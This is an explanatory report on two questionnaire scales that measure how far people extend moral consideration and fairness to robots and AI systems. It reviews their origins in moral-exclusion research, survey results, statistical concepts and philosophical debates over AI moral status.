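# Measuring moral consideration for AI: the scope-of-justice and moral-treatment scales

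## Moral consideration and the scope of justice

Moral consideration means treating an entity's interests, or the way others treat it, as mattering morally for its own sake. Psychologists who study attitudes to artificial intelligence usually use questionnaires to measure how far people extend moral consideration to robots and AI systems. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) used two short questionnaires in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. The scope-of-justice scale has three statements about whether fairness and related claims extend to robots and AIs. The moral-treatment scale has six statements about which ways of treating them are acceptable or wrong.

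A person answering both scales could say, without contradiction, that it is wrong to torture a robot but that considerations of fairness do not apply to it. She may think that cruelty coarsens whoever practises it, whether or not the victim feels anything. Or she may think that the robot can suffer and deserves pity, but that fairness concerns only those who live together and give as well as receive. Her first answer alone would suggest that she defends robots, and her second that she is indifferent to them.

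Her combination of answers is probably not rare. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, a 2024 experimental paper, cites earlier surveys in which most people did not explicitly regard AIs as subjects of moral consideration, but many gave some support to protecting them from cruel treatment. Philosophers are similarly divided over animals. In *Nonhuman Animals and the Scope of Justice*, Attfield and Humphreys (2025) observe that belief in obligations towards animals is widespread, but there is far less agreement on whether any of these are obligations of justice. Santa Clara University's *Who Counts?*, an introduction to moral community, names justice, compassion and a sense of obligation as ties that can bind a community's members, and a person can feel one of these without the others.

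Researchers also cannot reliably infer from a person's general principles which entities that person thinks deserve moral consideration. *Exploring the ins and outs of biodiversity in the moral community*, a survey about nature, matched roughly half its respondents to a recognisable ethical outlook, such as the view that all living things count. Those respondents did not always include the particular animals, fungi or ecosystems that their outlook implied, although people with more inclusive outlooks did include more entities overall. Researchers who want to know someone's views on robots therefore have to ask about robots specifically, using more than one question.

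A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong or benefit, and a moral agent is one that can do right or wrong. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. According to the earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues review, people tend to attribute more agency than patiency to AI systems such as ChatGPT. A person's moral circle is the boundary around the entities they count as moral patients, and their scope of justice is the range of entities to which they think considerations of fairness apply.

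There is dispute over how closely the moral circle and the scope of justice coincide. Pauketat and colleagues write that inclusion in the moral circle entails acceptance into the scope of justice. The woman above is a counterexample to this claim if she objects to torture for the robot's own sake, but not if she objects only because of what torture does to the torturer, since the robot was then never in her moral circle. Her position would then resemble what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls an indirect theory, on which animals warrant concern only through their relation to human beings. The phrase "moral consideration" can obscure this difference. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, use it as an umbrella term for debates about rights, patiency and the moral circle, and say that it need not imply intrinsic moral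 value. From here on, this report uses the phrase in the narrower sense of consideration for the entity's own sake.

### Moral exclusion, and a beetle

The scope of justice entered psychology through research on how people come to harm one another. In an influential account, *Moral exclusion and injustice*, the social psychologist Susan Opotow (1990) used the term moral exclusion for cases in which people place individuals or groups outside the boundary within which they think moral rules and fairness apply. Harming or exploiting those outside then seems acceptable, or even just. Her definition is deliberately broad, covering cases from discrimination to genocide.

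According to the theory, people can do great harm without giving up ordinary moral standards if they shrink the set of people to whom they apply those standards. *Justice seems not to be for all*, a review of this research by Lima-Nunes, Pereira and Correia, recounts the psychologist Morton Deutsch's example of Adolf Eichmann, a good family man who organised mass murder.

Researchers usually identify the scope of justice by three attitudes: the belief that considerations of fairness apply to a group, willingness to give it a share of the community's resources, and willingness to make sacrifices for its well-being. The scope-of-justice scale for AI is based on this work. Lima-Nunes and colleagues point out that exclusion has two meanings in this literature. A person may think that fairness permits treating a group worse because its members deserve less, as when an employer pays immigrants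 less because "they have earned less." Or she may think that fairness has no bearing on the group, which leaves her free to follow her own interests, as when an employer never considers what a fair wage for immigrants would be. Someone who denies that fairness applies to robots seems to exclude them in the second sense, but her answer alone doesn't rule out the first.

In Opotow's best-known test of the theory, published in 1993, participants read one of two versions of a textbook article about a beetle. One version described it as a natural insecticide and pollinator worth $1 billion a year, and the other described it as killing crops and eating stored grain, at a cost of $1 billion a year. Participants then gave their views on how people should treat the beetle. Those who had read that it was useful were more likely to include it in their scope of justice and more willing to protect it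 than those who had read that it was harmful.

The experiment also varied how severely the beetle's needs conflicted with human ones. Lima-Nunes and colleagues report that participants included the beetle in the scope of justice only when the conflict was mild, meaning it was questionable whether humans needed its habitat. In this mild-conflict condition, participants who saw the beetle as similar to themselves were more likely to think that fairness could apply to it, but perceived similarity did not by itself predict inclusion.

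One text presents the beetle as beneficial and the other as a pest, so the effect may come from usefulness, threat or both. A third text about a beetle that was neither helpful nor harmful would have helped to separate them. Later writers sometimes cite Opotow for the unqualified claim that similarity widens the moral circle. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) does this in predicting that people who see more overlap between humans and AIs will grant AIs more consideration. The beetle experiment supports the claim about similarity only where little is at stake for humans.

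In a follow-up study, *Predicting Protection* (Opotow, 1994), 432 high school students allocated a resource to a beetle and rated the attitudes that marked out their scope of justice. Students who saw the beetle as needy tended to include it in that scope and to protect it. Those who saw it as complex also tended to include it, but were no more protective. The beetle's usefulness had a strong effect on protection that did not pass through the scope of justice. So in these data, students could protect the beetle for reasons that had little to do with fairness, and including it in their scope of justice did not always lead them to protect it. Students who thought the beetle was intelligent were more likely to exclude it, which Opotow had not expected. It would be rash to apply that result to machines, but it is a reason not to assume that an entity gains moral consideration simply by seeming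 intelligent.

After the beetle study, researchers returned to human outgroups before applying the measure to AI. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) traces the scale to Opotow's 1993 paper and lists Muslims, Jews, Roma and insects among the groups to which researchers have since applied it. The psychologists Márton Hadarics and Anna Kende wrote a version for human groups. Pauketat and Anthis adapted that version to "artificial beings", and knew of no earlier study that had explicitly examined the moral exclusion of AIs.

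They made the transfer by analogy, expecting the psychology of relations between human groups, and between humans and animals, to extend to relations between humans and AIs. Substratism, a proposed counterpart to speciesism (ranking beings by species), means valuing an entity less because it is made of artificial rather than biological material. There is some evidence that attitudes carry over in this way. Manoli and Pauketat, in *Moral spillover in human-AI interaction*, cite research in which children's moral consideration for a living dog extended to a robot dog.

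The analogy is imperfect, though, because a respondent who denies that fairness applies to a chatbot may be prejudiced or may be correct. Someone who denies that it applies to Roma is wrong about them, so "exclusion" is the right word for that error.

### What people think AI is owed, and what it is owed

A survey of attitudes can measure what people think AI systems are owed, but it cannot establish on its own whether she is correct. Philosophers disagree about how those attitudes relate to what AI systems are in fact owed.

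On the property-based view, an entity's moral status depends on its own characteristics. In their review of 294 academic works, Harris and Anthis found that writers most often proposed sentience or consciousness as the relevant property; others proposed interests, autonomy, rationality or self-control. People's attitudes toward an entity don't give it any of these properties. If the capacity to suffer is what matters, then whether a machine is a moral patient depends on whether it can suffer, even if everyone in the country rates every statement 1 or everyone rates every statement 7. Because attitudes can be mistaken in this way, *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* recommends building AIs that tend to provoke reactions in users that match the AIs' real moral status, and avoiding AIs whose status is unclear.

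The main objection to the property-based view is that nobody can observe the property directly. People infer pain in one another and in animals from behaviour, anatomy and common descent, but a language model trained on human writing can produce the behaviour without sharing the anatomy or descent. The criterion therefore gives little guidance on how to treat AI. The 2023 paper *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* offers a way to act without settling whether an AI system is conscious. Its moral premise is that humans have a duty to extend consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance, given the evidence, of being conscious. Its factual premise is that some AI systems will meet that condition by 2030. This argument keeps the property-based view but requires only a probability of consciousness, which shifts much of the dispute to which chances are small enough to neglect.

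On the social-relational view of the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, relations help to constitute moral status, so an entity's standing depends partly on how people treat it in actual social situations, rather than on an inner property that they must first detect. A robot dog that a family names, talks to and mourns has a place in their moral life that an identical one in a warehouse lacks. Harris and Anthis classed 23 of the 294 works they reviewed as mainly social-relational, compared with 16 as consequentialist and 15 as deontological (based on duties).

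Critics reply that the view makes wrongs depend on who happens to care. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, gave the classic form of this complaint in a passage that appears in Animals Voice's *Animal Nations*. He was criticizing a crude version of contractarianism, the theory that morality is a set of rules people agree to. He wrote that on such a theory there would be nothing wrong with apartheid if few white South Africans were upset by it. A similar objection applies to the social-relational view. If being treated as a moral patient helps to make something a moral patient, then a society that consistently treats a group as things seems to remove part of the basis for objecting to that treatment.

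A defender of the relational view can answer that relations are more than sentiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* describes a similar argument about species, that being human may matter because of the category's social meaning, which structures institutions and people's understanding of themselves, and not because of biology. Such meanings do not disappear when a majority stops caring. This answer helps only partly, since institutions can be as unjust as feelings, and a critic will ask what standard the relational theorist uses to condemn unjust institutions.

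The two views have nearly the same practical implications for the two scales. On the property-based view, a score is evidence about the respondent, not about the machine, unless there is separate reason to think respondents can tell which machines have the property. On the social-relational view, a score bears somewhat more on the machine's moral status, because attitudes are part of the relevant relations. But Gunkel's criterion concerns how machines are treated in actual situations, and a rating on a screen is at best a sign of that treatment.

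### The statistics in plain words

A rating scale records agreement as a number, for example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 4 as the midpoint. A person who rates three statements 6, 5 and 4 gets a score of 5, the average of the three. A group can average 4 because its members are undecided or because they are split evenly between 1 and 7.

A correlation, written *r*, expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both always rise together). In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, how often people interacted with AI devices correlated at .40 with how often they encountered AI in the media. People who reported more of one tended to report more of the other, with many exceptions.

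Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers to a scale's statements are with one another, and normally lies between 0 and 1. Researchers often treat .70 as acceptable. Pauketat and Anthis's four statements about AI as a threat to human identity had an alpha of only .37. The statement that robots should be able to evolve independently of humanity did not fit with the rest, and removing it raised alpha to .50, which is still poor. In the first experiment by Pauketat and colleagues, the three-statement scope-of-justice scale had an alpha of .90 and the six-statement moral-treatment scale .89. Because alpha also rises with the number of statements, these nearly equal values correspond to different average correlations between statements. By the standard formula, the average is about .75 on the short scale and .57 on the long one. The higher correlation may mean that the three statements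 are more precise or only that they are more repetitive.

The share of variance explained is the portion of the differences between people on one measure that other measures account for. For two measures, it is the square of their correlation, so an *r* of .40 corresponds to 16%. With several predictors, researchers write it as R². In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, demographics such as age and gender together explained 10% of the variance in how much mind people attributed to future AIs. "Explained" doesn't imply a cause.

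Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups (the standard deviation). Pauketat and colleagues told some participants that a fictional assistant called Corion was autonomous and told others that it was not, then asked everyone to rate its autonomy from 0 to 100. The averages were 74.74 and 11.58, a gap of about 63 points. The standard deviation was about 20 points, so *d* is about 3.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this effect is very large, as expected when participants have just been told whether Corion is autonomous. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that a randomly chosen member of the higher group outscores a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

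Partial eta squared serves a similar purpose in experiments that vary several things at once. Suppose researchers describe an AI as sentient or not and, separately, as autonomous or not. Of 100 units of variation in the answers, the sentience text accounts for 6, the autonomy text for 10, and differences among people who read the same texts for the remaining 84. Partial eta squared for sentience leaves out autonomy's 10 units and divides 6 by 6 plus 84, which gives about .07. These values make effects look smaller than they are. With two groups of equal size and nothing else varied, a medium *d* of 0.5 corresponds to a partial eta squared of only about .06.

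Factor analysis looks for a smaller number of underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many measures. If pupils' marks in algebra and geometry are closely related, and so are their marks in French and Spanish, but the two pairs are only loosely related, the analysis yields two factors. Calling them "mathematics" and "languages" is the researcher's interpretation. Pauketat and Anthis applied the method to eight measures of moral consideration for AIs and arrived at three dimensions, whose names are also interpretations.

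## The scope-of-justice scale for AI

The scope-of-justice scale for AI has three statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 7:

- considerations of fairness apply to robots and AIs too;
- the respondent is willing to make personal sacrifices for the well-being of robots and AIs;
- the respondent is willing to give robots and AIs a share of the community's resources.

Only one of the three items mentions fairness, and the other two concern what the respondent would give up. The respondent's score is the average of all three.

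### From Muslims and Roma to "artificial beings"

The statements come from Susan Opotow's 1993 beetle study. Hadarics and Kende (2018), in *Moral foundations of positive and negative intergroup behavior*, adapted them to Hungarian for research on human groups. Hadarics, Szabó and Kende (2020), in *The Relationship Between Collective Narcissism and Group-Based Moral Exclusion*, published the wording of all three statements they used to ask Hungarians about Muslim immigrants and Roma. Respondents rated whether "considerations of fairness apply" to the group too, whether they would "make personal sacrifices to help or foster" its well-being, and whether they would "allocate a share of community resources" to it.

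Pauketat and Anthis adapted these statements by replacing the human group with "artificial beings." In their later experiments, Pauketat and colleagues used "robots/AIs." Both articles quote only the fairness statement, so the content given here for the other two comes from the Hungarian version. The change of noun may matter a little, because a respondent might grant fairness to an "artificial being" more readily than to an "AI." Pauketat and Anthis note that some philosophers tie "being" more closely than "entity" to personhood and life.

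A Hungarian study by Hadarics and colleagues provided good evidence that the three statements measured a single attitude. Its sample resembled the national population in age, gender, education and type of residence. In the final sample, 547 people answered about Muslim immigrants and 512 about Roma. The study also measured perceived threat and social distance, meaning how uncomfortable respondents would feel if a colleague or their child's partner belonged to the group. A model that treated exclusion, threat and distance as separate attitudes fitted the answers better than one that merged them. But the attitudes were closely related. Exclusion of Muslim immigrants correlated at .78 with social distance and .77 with perceived threat, so the scale measured something only slightly narrower than general hostility to Muslims.

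### Which way the score runs

Researchers have scored the same three answers in opposite directions, so that a higher number means either more inclusion in the scope of justice or more exclusion from it. Suppose someone answers 3 to the fairness statement, 2 to the sacrifice statement and 2 to the resources statement. Scored for inclusion, the average is 2.33. To score for exclusion, a researcher subtracts each answer from 8, which gives 5, 6 and 6 and an average of 5.67.

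Hadarics and colleagues reversed the answers because their predictions were about exclusion. Pauketat and Anthis also reversed them, so a high score in their results means that the respondent excludes AIs. In the later experiments, Pauketat and colleagues averaged the answers without reversing them, so a high score means that the respondent includes AIs.

Pauketat and Anthis list a mean of 5.00 under the label "Scope of Justice", but they score the scale in the opposite direction from the later experiments. On the later scoring the mean is 3.00, one point below the midpoint of 4. A reader who knows only the later experiments would misread the 5.00 as showing that Americans were fairly willing to extend fairness to machines. The standard deviation is 1.64 under either scoring. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of respondents would lie above the midpoint on the later scoring,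 but this estimate is crude because answers cannot go below 1 and may well bunch there.

The same conversion gives average inclusion scores for each generation in the 2022 paper: 3.15 for Generation Z, 3.22 for millennials, 2.48 for Generation X and 2.32 for baby boomers. Younger respondents were more inclusive, but every generation leaned toward exclusion on average. Pauketat and Anthis had not planned this comparison in advance, and only 22 of their respondents were boomers.

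Reversal also changes the sign of every correlation and regression coefficient. If science fiction fans are more willing to include AIs, then being a fan is positively related to the score under one paper's scoring and negatively related under the other's.

### American opinion before ChatGPT

Pauketat and Anthis surveyed 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. The average age was 34, 60% were women, and the sample leaned liberal. About 39% owned a robot or AI device, but only 4% worked with one. The questionnaire described current artificial beings as those existing in 2021, and Pauketat and Anthis announced the paper's publication in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The mean of 3.00 therefore dates from a time when few people had held a long conversation with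 a machine, and it would be a mistake to quote it as present opinion.

It is also unclear which machines the respondents had in mind. They read that artificial beings were intelligent entities built by humans, such as robots, problem-solving computer programs or virtual copies of human brains, and that these might exist now or in the future. A respondent could reasonably think that fairness applies to a copied human brain but not to a chess program, but could not express this view through the three statements.

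Answers to other questions in the survey suggest that it matters whether respondents have present or future AIs in mind. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 whether the feelings of artificial beings were worth the same as human feelings, and the average was 1.92 for current beings and 3.15 for future ones. Respondents thinking of the distant future may therefore have answered the scope-of-justice statements more generously than those thinking of current AIs. Pauketat and Anthis recommend that researchers specify which they mean.

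The three answers were highly consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of .91.

### Who excludes AI

The survey's main aim was to find out which kinds of people extend moral consideration to AIs. Pauketat and Anthis used regression, which estimates how each predictor relates to an outcome when the others are held constant. They added the predictors in six groups: demographics, attitudes to the distant and the future, social identities, expansive beliefs (such as seeing oneself as a citizen of the world), attitudes to technology, and emotions.

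The results take the form of standardised coefficients. A coefficient of .48 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on the predictor are, on average, .48 of a standard deviation higher on the outcome, if they are alike on the other predictors in the model. The four largest coefficients for the scope-of-justice scale were these:

| Predictor | What a high scorer thinks or feels | Coefficient, scored as exclusion | Coefficient, scored as inclusion |
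|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | Artificial beings count for less than humans | .48 | −.48 |
| Techno-animism | Technology can have something like a spirit | −.38 | .38 |
| Sci-fi fan identity | Being a science fiction fan is part of who I am | −.36 | .36 |
| Positive emotions | I feel respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement towards AIs | −.29 | .29 |

Of the four predictors, substratism is associated with more exclusion and the other three with less, so only substratism has a positive coefficient in the original results. The scale has a standard deviation of 1.64, so this coefficient amounts to about 0.8 of a point.

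Each coefficient in the table comes from the step at which Pauketat and Anthis first added the predictor, so it controls for predictors added earlier but not for those added later. The table is therefore not a strict ranking. They added fan identity before techno-animism, and both before substratism, so the −.36 for fan identity may include some of the influence of beliefs about spirits in machines or of attitudes to artificial material. Substratism has the largest coefficient even though the model already controlled for fan identity and techno-animism, which makes its lead more impressive. They added positive emotions last, when the least variation remained to be explained.

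Together, the predictors explained 70% of the variance in the score. Demographics accounted for 13%, social identities for a further 11%, expansive beliefs for 21%, attitudes to technology for 20% and emotions for 5%. Attitudes to the future added nothing. With thirty predictors and fewer than 300 people, a model will fit some chance patterns in the sample, and a standard correction for this lowers the figure to 66%.

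Even 66% is very high for a survey of attitudes. When Pauketat and Anthis used the same predictors for the breadth of respondents' moral circles in general, including neighbours, refugees, chickens and coral reefs, they explained only 17%. The figure for AI is probably higher because several of the predictors are themselves attitudes to AI, though attitudes to AI may also be unusually predictable.

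Feeling threatened by AI barely predicted whether people excluded it. Pauketat and Anthis had expected it to, because people exclude human groups that they find threatening. The coefficient was .06 for the threat of losing jobs and safety and .01 for the threat to human identity. Negative emotions such as fear and disgust also had little predictive value (−.05). So did favouring a social hierarchy in which some groups dominate others (.02), which Pauketat and Anthis had also expected to predict exclusion.

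This is some evidence against the analogy between AIs and human outgroups on which the scale depends. Threat and exclusion were closely related for Muslim immigrants in Hungary but not for AIs in America. The comparison is rough, because the Hungarian figure is a plain correlation while the American one is a coefficient with many controls, and the American measure of identity threat was unreliable. Few respondents in the American sample favoured hierarchy, which would make any effect hard to find. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that AI may not seem threatening unless something brings the threat to mind, such as reading about machines replacing workers. That was more plausible in 2021 than it is now, and a repeat of the survey might well show that threat is now related to exclusion.

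### Does substratism explain exclusion or restate it?

One of the six statements in the substratism measure is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Someone who agrees with this will probably disagree that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings. The two answers may express the same opinion. If so, substratism predicts exclusion from the scope of justice because the two measures overlap, not because prejudice against artificial material leads people to exclude AIs.

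The statements are not equivalent, however, because the substratism statement makes a comparison, while the exclusion statement concerns whether fairness applies at all. A person can think that a dog counts for less than a child and also that it would be unfair to feed one of her two dogs and starve the other. If she took the same view of robots, she would score high on that substratism statement and low on exclusion. The reverse combination is harder to make sense of, because someone who thinks that artificial beings count for as much as humans, but that fairness doesn't apply to them, would need an unusual theory of fairness.

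The results are consistent with a partial overlap between substratism and exclusion. If the two were the same opinion and the survey measured both well, the coefficient should be much closer to 1 than .48, even with controls for other attitudes. More substratist respondents also attributed less mind to future AIs (coefficient −.30), which has less to do with moral status. If substratism merely restated the view that AIs don't deserve fairness, it would not obviously predict this, though people who dislike the idea of moral claims by machines may deny them minds for the same reason.

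To settle the question, researchers would need to test whether the substratism statements and the scope-of-justice statements form separate dimensions, as Hadarics and colleagues did for exclusion and threat. Pauketat and Anthis did not test this, because their factor analysis covered only their measures of moral consideration. Respondents also rated both sets of statements on the same sliding scale of agreement, which tends to raise correlations regardless of content.

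The word "substratism" is also a problem. It means valuing an entity less because of what it is made of, but the statement about counting for less doesn't specify a reason. A respondent may agree with it because she thinks silicon is inferior to flesh, or because she thinks that no machine will ever feel anything and that whatever cannot feel counts for less. The second reason is a belief about minds, possibly a false one, rather than a prejudice about material. A respondent who holds it might change her answer if she became convinced that a machine was in pain.

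To isolate substratism, researchers would have to compare beings that differ in substrate but not in mind. They could describe two beings with the same capacity for pleasure and pain, one biological and one artificial, and ask whether it is worse to hurt the biological one. Without such a control, the coefficient of .48 shows only that people who rank artificial beings lower also tend to exclude them, not why they rank them lower. Pauketat and Anthis call substratism a prejudice and propose research on how to reduce it. The term fits the aim of the Sentience Institute, where they work, which is to widen the moral circle, but their evidence does not yet fully support it.

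The same suspicion applies, less strongly, to the index of positive emotions, which includes respect and compassion for AIs. Compassion is a response to suffering, so someone who feels it for a robot already partly treats the robot as a moral patient. Of the four predictors, fan identity is the least open to this suspicion, because someone can like science fiction without believing that machines are owed anything. But a single survey can't show whether science fiction widens people's scope of justice or whether people already inclined to sympathise with robots enjoy stories about them.

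### What "fairness applies to robots/AIs" can mean

For human groups, the fairness statement is reasonably clear. A Hungarian who agrees that considerations of fairness apply to Roma too most likely means that Roma are owed fair treatment. She may also think that Roma owe others fair treatment, but the two go together because adult humans are both moral patients and moral agents.

When the sentence is about machines, it has at least three possible meanings. It can mean that people should treat robots and AIs fairly, which is what the scale is supposed to measure. It can also mean that robots and AIs should treat people fairly, for instance that a program sorting job applications should not mark women down. Or it can mean that damaging or misusing a robot is unfair to its owner.

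Respondents could plausibly take "fairness" to mean fair behaviour by the machine. In discussions of AI, the word usually refers to how systems treat people, and people attribute more moral agency than patiency to AI systems. When introducing the scope of justice, Pauketat and colleagues mention fairness as a fundamental challenge for a future with general-purpose AI. Pauketat and Anthis acknowledge that respondents may have understood undefined terms such as "rights" and "suffering" in different ways, and "fairness" seems at least as open to differing interpretations.

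The other two statements help to rule out the unintended meanings. Someone who thinks only that machines should behave fairly has no reason to make personal sacrifices for their well-being or to give them a share of the community's resources. Someone concerned only about owners also has little reason to make those sacrifices, unless she takes "well-being" to mean good working order and wants to avoid paying for repairs.

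The resources statement is less effective at ruling out concern for owners. Robots and AI systems use electricity, land and public money, and a respondent may agree that the community should provide these because people benefit, as she might for railways. When the group is Roma or Muslim immigrants, a share of resources clearly means a share for the people themselves. The AI version of the scale therefore relies mainly on the sacrifice statement to capture concern for the machine's own interests.

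Averaging reduces the error from a misread statement but does not remove it. A respondent who thinks that AIs must never discriminate but are owed nothing would answer 7, 1 and 1 if she misread the fairness statement. Her score would be 3.00, which is exactly the average in the 2022 survey and the same score as a respondent who answers 3 to every statement. If she had understood the fairness statement as intended, she would have scored 1.

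Probably few respondents read the fairness statement as being about how AIs should treat people. If a large share had, their answers to it would have had little relation to their answers about sacrifice and resources, and alpha would have been well below .91. This is fairly good evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Agreeing with any of the three statements expresses more concern for AI, so people who are generally enthusiastic about AI, or who tend to agree with survey statements, will give consistent answers without thinking hard about any of them. Publishing the average for each statement would be a more direct check, because it would show whether the fairness statement stands out. It would be better still to split that statement into two, one about how people should treat AIs and the other about how AIs should treat people.

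Low scores are ambiguous too, since a respondent may think that fairness is irrelevant to AIs or that AIs have done harm and deserve nothing. Olson, Cheung and colleagues (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Meanings of Moral Exclusion*, ran two experiments and found evidence compatible with both kinds of exclusion, and preliminary signs that they have different causes. Respondents of either kind would disagree with the sacrifice and resources statements, so these statements do not distinguish between them. Perceived threat did not predict exclusion in the 2022 survey, which suggests that most people who excluded AIs thought fairness was irrelevant to AIs, not that AIs had forfeited it. However, this inference rests only on a null result.

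A drawback of the sacrifice statement is that agreeing with it requires more than a belief in fairness. Many people think fairness applies to strangers in distant countries but would not make personal sacrifices for them. A person who accepts that AIs should be treated fairly but gives little to anyone will get a low score. Pauketat and Anthis did not ask respondents to rate the same three statements about any human group or animal, so it is impossible to tell how much of the distance between 3.00 and the midpoint reflects reluctance about AI and how much reflects a general reluctance to make sacrifices and share resources.

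## The moral-treatment scale for AI

The scope-of-justice scale is mostly about what respondents would give AIs, while half of the moral-treatment scale is about what people must not do to them. Respondents rate six statements from 1 to 7:

- robots and AIs deserve respectful treatment;
- they deserve a place in the moral circle;
- physically damaging them without their consent is wrong;
- re-programming them without their consent is wrong;
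- torturing them is wrong;
- their welfare is among the most important social issues in the world today.

Pauketat and colleagues quote only two of the scale's six statements, those about respect and physical damage. They credit the scale to data from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute's recurring poll of Americans. The full list comes from a supplement to that survey, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), where the six statements form an index called "AI Treatment." Both quoted statements match the index word for word, so the other four are very probably the same too.

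The original statements, except the one about welfare, referred to "sentient robots/AIs." Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) put them to 1,232 Americans in late 2021 in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. The 2023 supplement dropped the word "sentient" so that researchers could compare answers with and without it. The later version is harder to answer because respondents have to decide for themselves whether the machine can be happy or suffer, which respondents in 2021 could take for granted.

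The welfare statement is also a much stronger claim than the others. Someone can think that a robot's pain matters a good deal and still rank it below war and poverty. In 2021, about three-quarters of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only about a quarter agreed with the welfare statement.

The scale's alpha was .89, .87, .88 and .87 in the four experiments by Pauketat and colleagues. The answers are therefore fairly consistent across the statements, but this doesn't show that respondents accept the statements' assumptions.

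### Consent and bodies

The phrase "without their consent" makes sense only if a machine can give or refuse consent. A respondent who thinks no machine can do either has no obvious way to answer. She may reason that everything people do to machines is done without consent, so the statement about damage implies that it is wrong to scrap a worn-out robot vacuum cleaner, or she may think the statement is confused. Either way, she will probably disagree with it, which will lower her score.

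She may still care about AI. Dogs can't consent to surgery, but people who love their dogs still take them to the vet, because they judge treatment for a patient that can't consent by whether it is good for the patient. She might likewise think that engineers should re-program a robot in distress whether or not it agrees. Suppose she answers 7 on respect, the moral circle and torture, 4 on welfare, and 1 on both consent statements. Her score is 4.5. Answering 7 on the consent statements would raise it to 6.5, so her views about consent lower her score by two points on a scale that is supposed to measure concern.

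Respondents to the 2021 survey supported a ban on developing AI sentience more strongly than a ban on using sentient AIs for labour without their consent. In their report on the survey, Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this may be because people don't see consent as applicable to AIs. Respondents could also choose "No opinion", and an average of 17% did so across the treatment statements. The researchers counted these answers as 4. The later experiments used a slider from 1 to 7, so respondents who rejected the question had little better option than to leave the slider near the middle.

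The consent statements also rest on a different moral idea from the statements about torture and welfare. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen distinguishes a morality of respect, which recognises rational agents' authority to direct their own lives, from a morality of humanity, which is concerned with welfare. He thinks it plausible that only the morality of humanity protects many animals, and argues that there could be autonomous beings without welfare, which only the morality of respect would protect. A respondent who thinks AIs are like animals could consistently agree with the statements about torture and disagree with those about consent, but her average score would look like lukewarm support.

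The statement about physical damage also assumes that an AI has a body, but the definition in the 2021 survey covered AIs "with or without a physical body." A chatbot runs on servers, and smashing one of them may not affect the chatbot. A respondent thinking of chatbots could therefore disagree with the statement even if a chatbot's deletion would horrify her.

Researchers can avoid this problem by showing respondents a robot with a body. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), 201 participants each watched one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, of people physically mistreating a robot. One robot was mechanical with many legs, one walked on two legs, and one was a humanoid. How human participants found the robot differed significantly across the three videos, so a question about "robots" is imprecise even when everyone pictures one with a body.

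"Torturing" has a similar difficulty, since it suggests a victim who can suffer. Someone certain that machines feel nothing may agree with the statement (a 7) because torture is always wrong, or disagree (a 1) because nothing anyone does to a machine is torture. Pauketat and colleagues also warn that such a strong word may prompt people to give the answer they think others approve of.

### Wronging the robot or wronging someone else

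Even respondents who accept a statement's assumptions may agree with it for reasons unrelated to the machine. *Moral Status*, a chapter on whom moral obligations are owed to, compares gratuitously harming a person with gratuitously destroying a beautiful painting or a working car. Harming the person wrongs that person, while destroying the object, if it is wrong, wrongs the people with a claim to it, and nobody thinks that it wrongs the car.

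A direct reason not to mistreat a robot is that doing so wrongs the robot. Indirect reasons are that it damages someone's property, makes the person who does it more callous, or upsets people who see it. Only the direct reason amounts to moral consideration for the robot.

Respondents can agree for indirect reasons with the statements about damage, re-programming and torture, because none of the three specifies why the act is wrong. Two of them mention the robot's own consent, which makes the direct reading more natural, but someone thinking about vandalism may overlook it. The other three statements are about what AIs deserve or how they fare, and are harder to accept for indirect reasons. A respondent with only indirect reasons might therefore answer 7 to the first three and 1 to the others. Her score would be 4, the same as someone who is undecided about everything.

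A follow-up question would separate the two kinds of reason much better. Researchers could ask whether damaging the robot would still be wrong if the person who did it owned the robot, nobody ever found out, and the act had no effect on how that person treated anyone else. A respondent who still says yes probably has more than an indirect reason.

### Is it worse to be cruel to a robot than it is good to be kind to one?

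The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that indirect reasons apply unevenly to good and bad treatment. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim that "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness", and his remark that he has no matching intuition about virtue. A man who kicks a robot dog may really be cruel, but petting it doesn't make him kind. Sparrow argues that virtue, unlike vice, requires practical wisdom, and that a wise person directs kindness at beings that can feel.

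The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replied that vice requires practical wisdom too, since someone who sets out to harm a robot must know where it is vulnerable. This reply is weak because knowing where to strike is a skill, whereas practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense includes knowing what is worth doing.

If ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition, they should condemn bad treatment of robots more strongly than they praise equally good treatment. To test this, Wang and colleagues prepared 40 short stories about how people treat robots, at ten levels from least to most morally permissible. They assigned each of 146 American adults to one level. Participants read four stories. For each story, they rated the person on 24 statements about prudence, justice, courage and temperance, then rated the act's permissibility on three more statements, all on a scale from 1 to 10.

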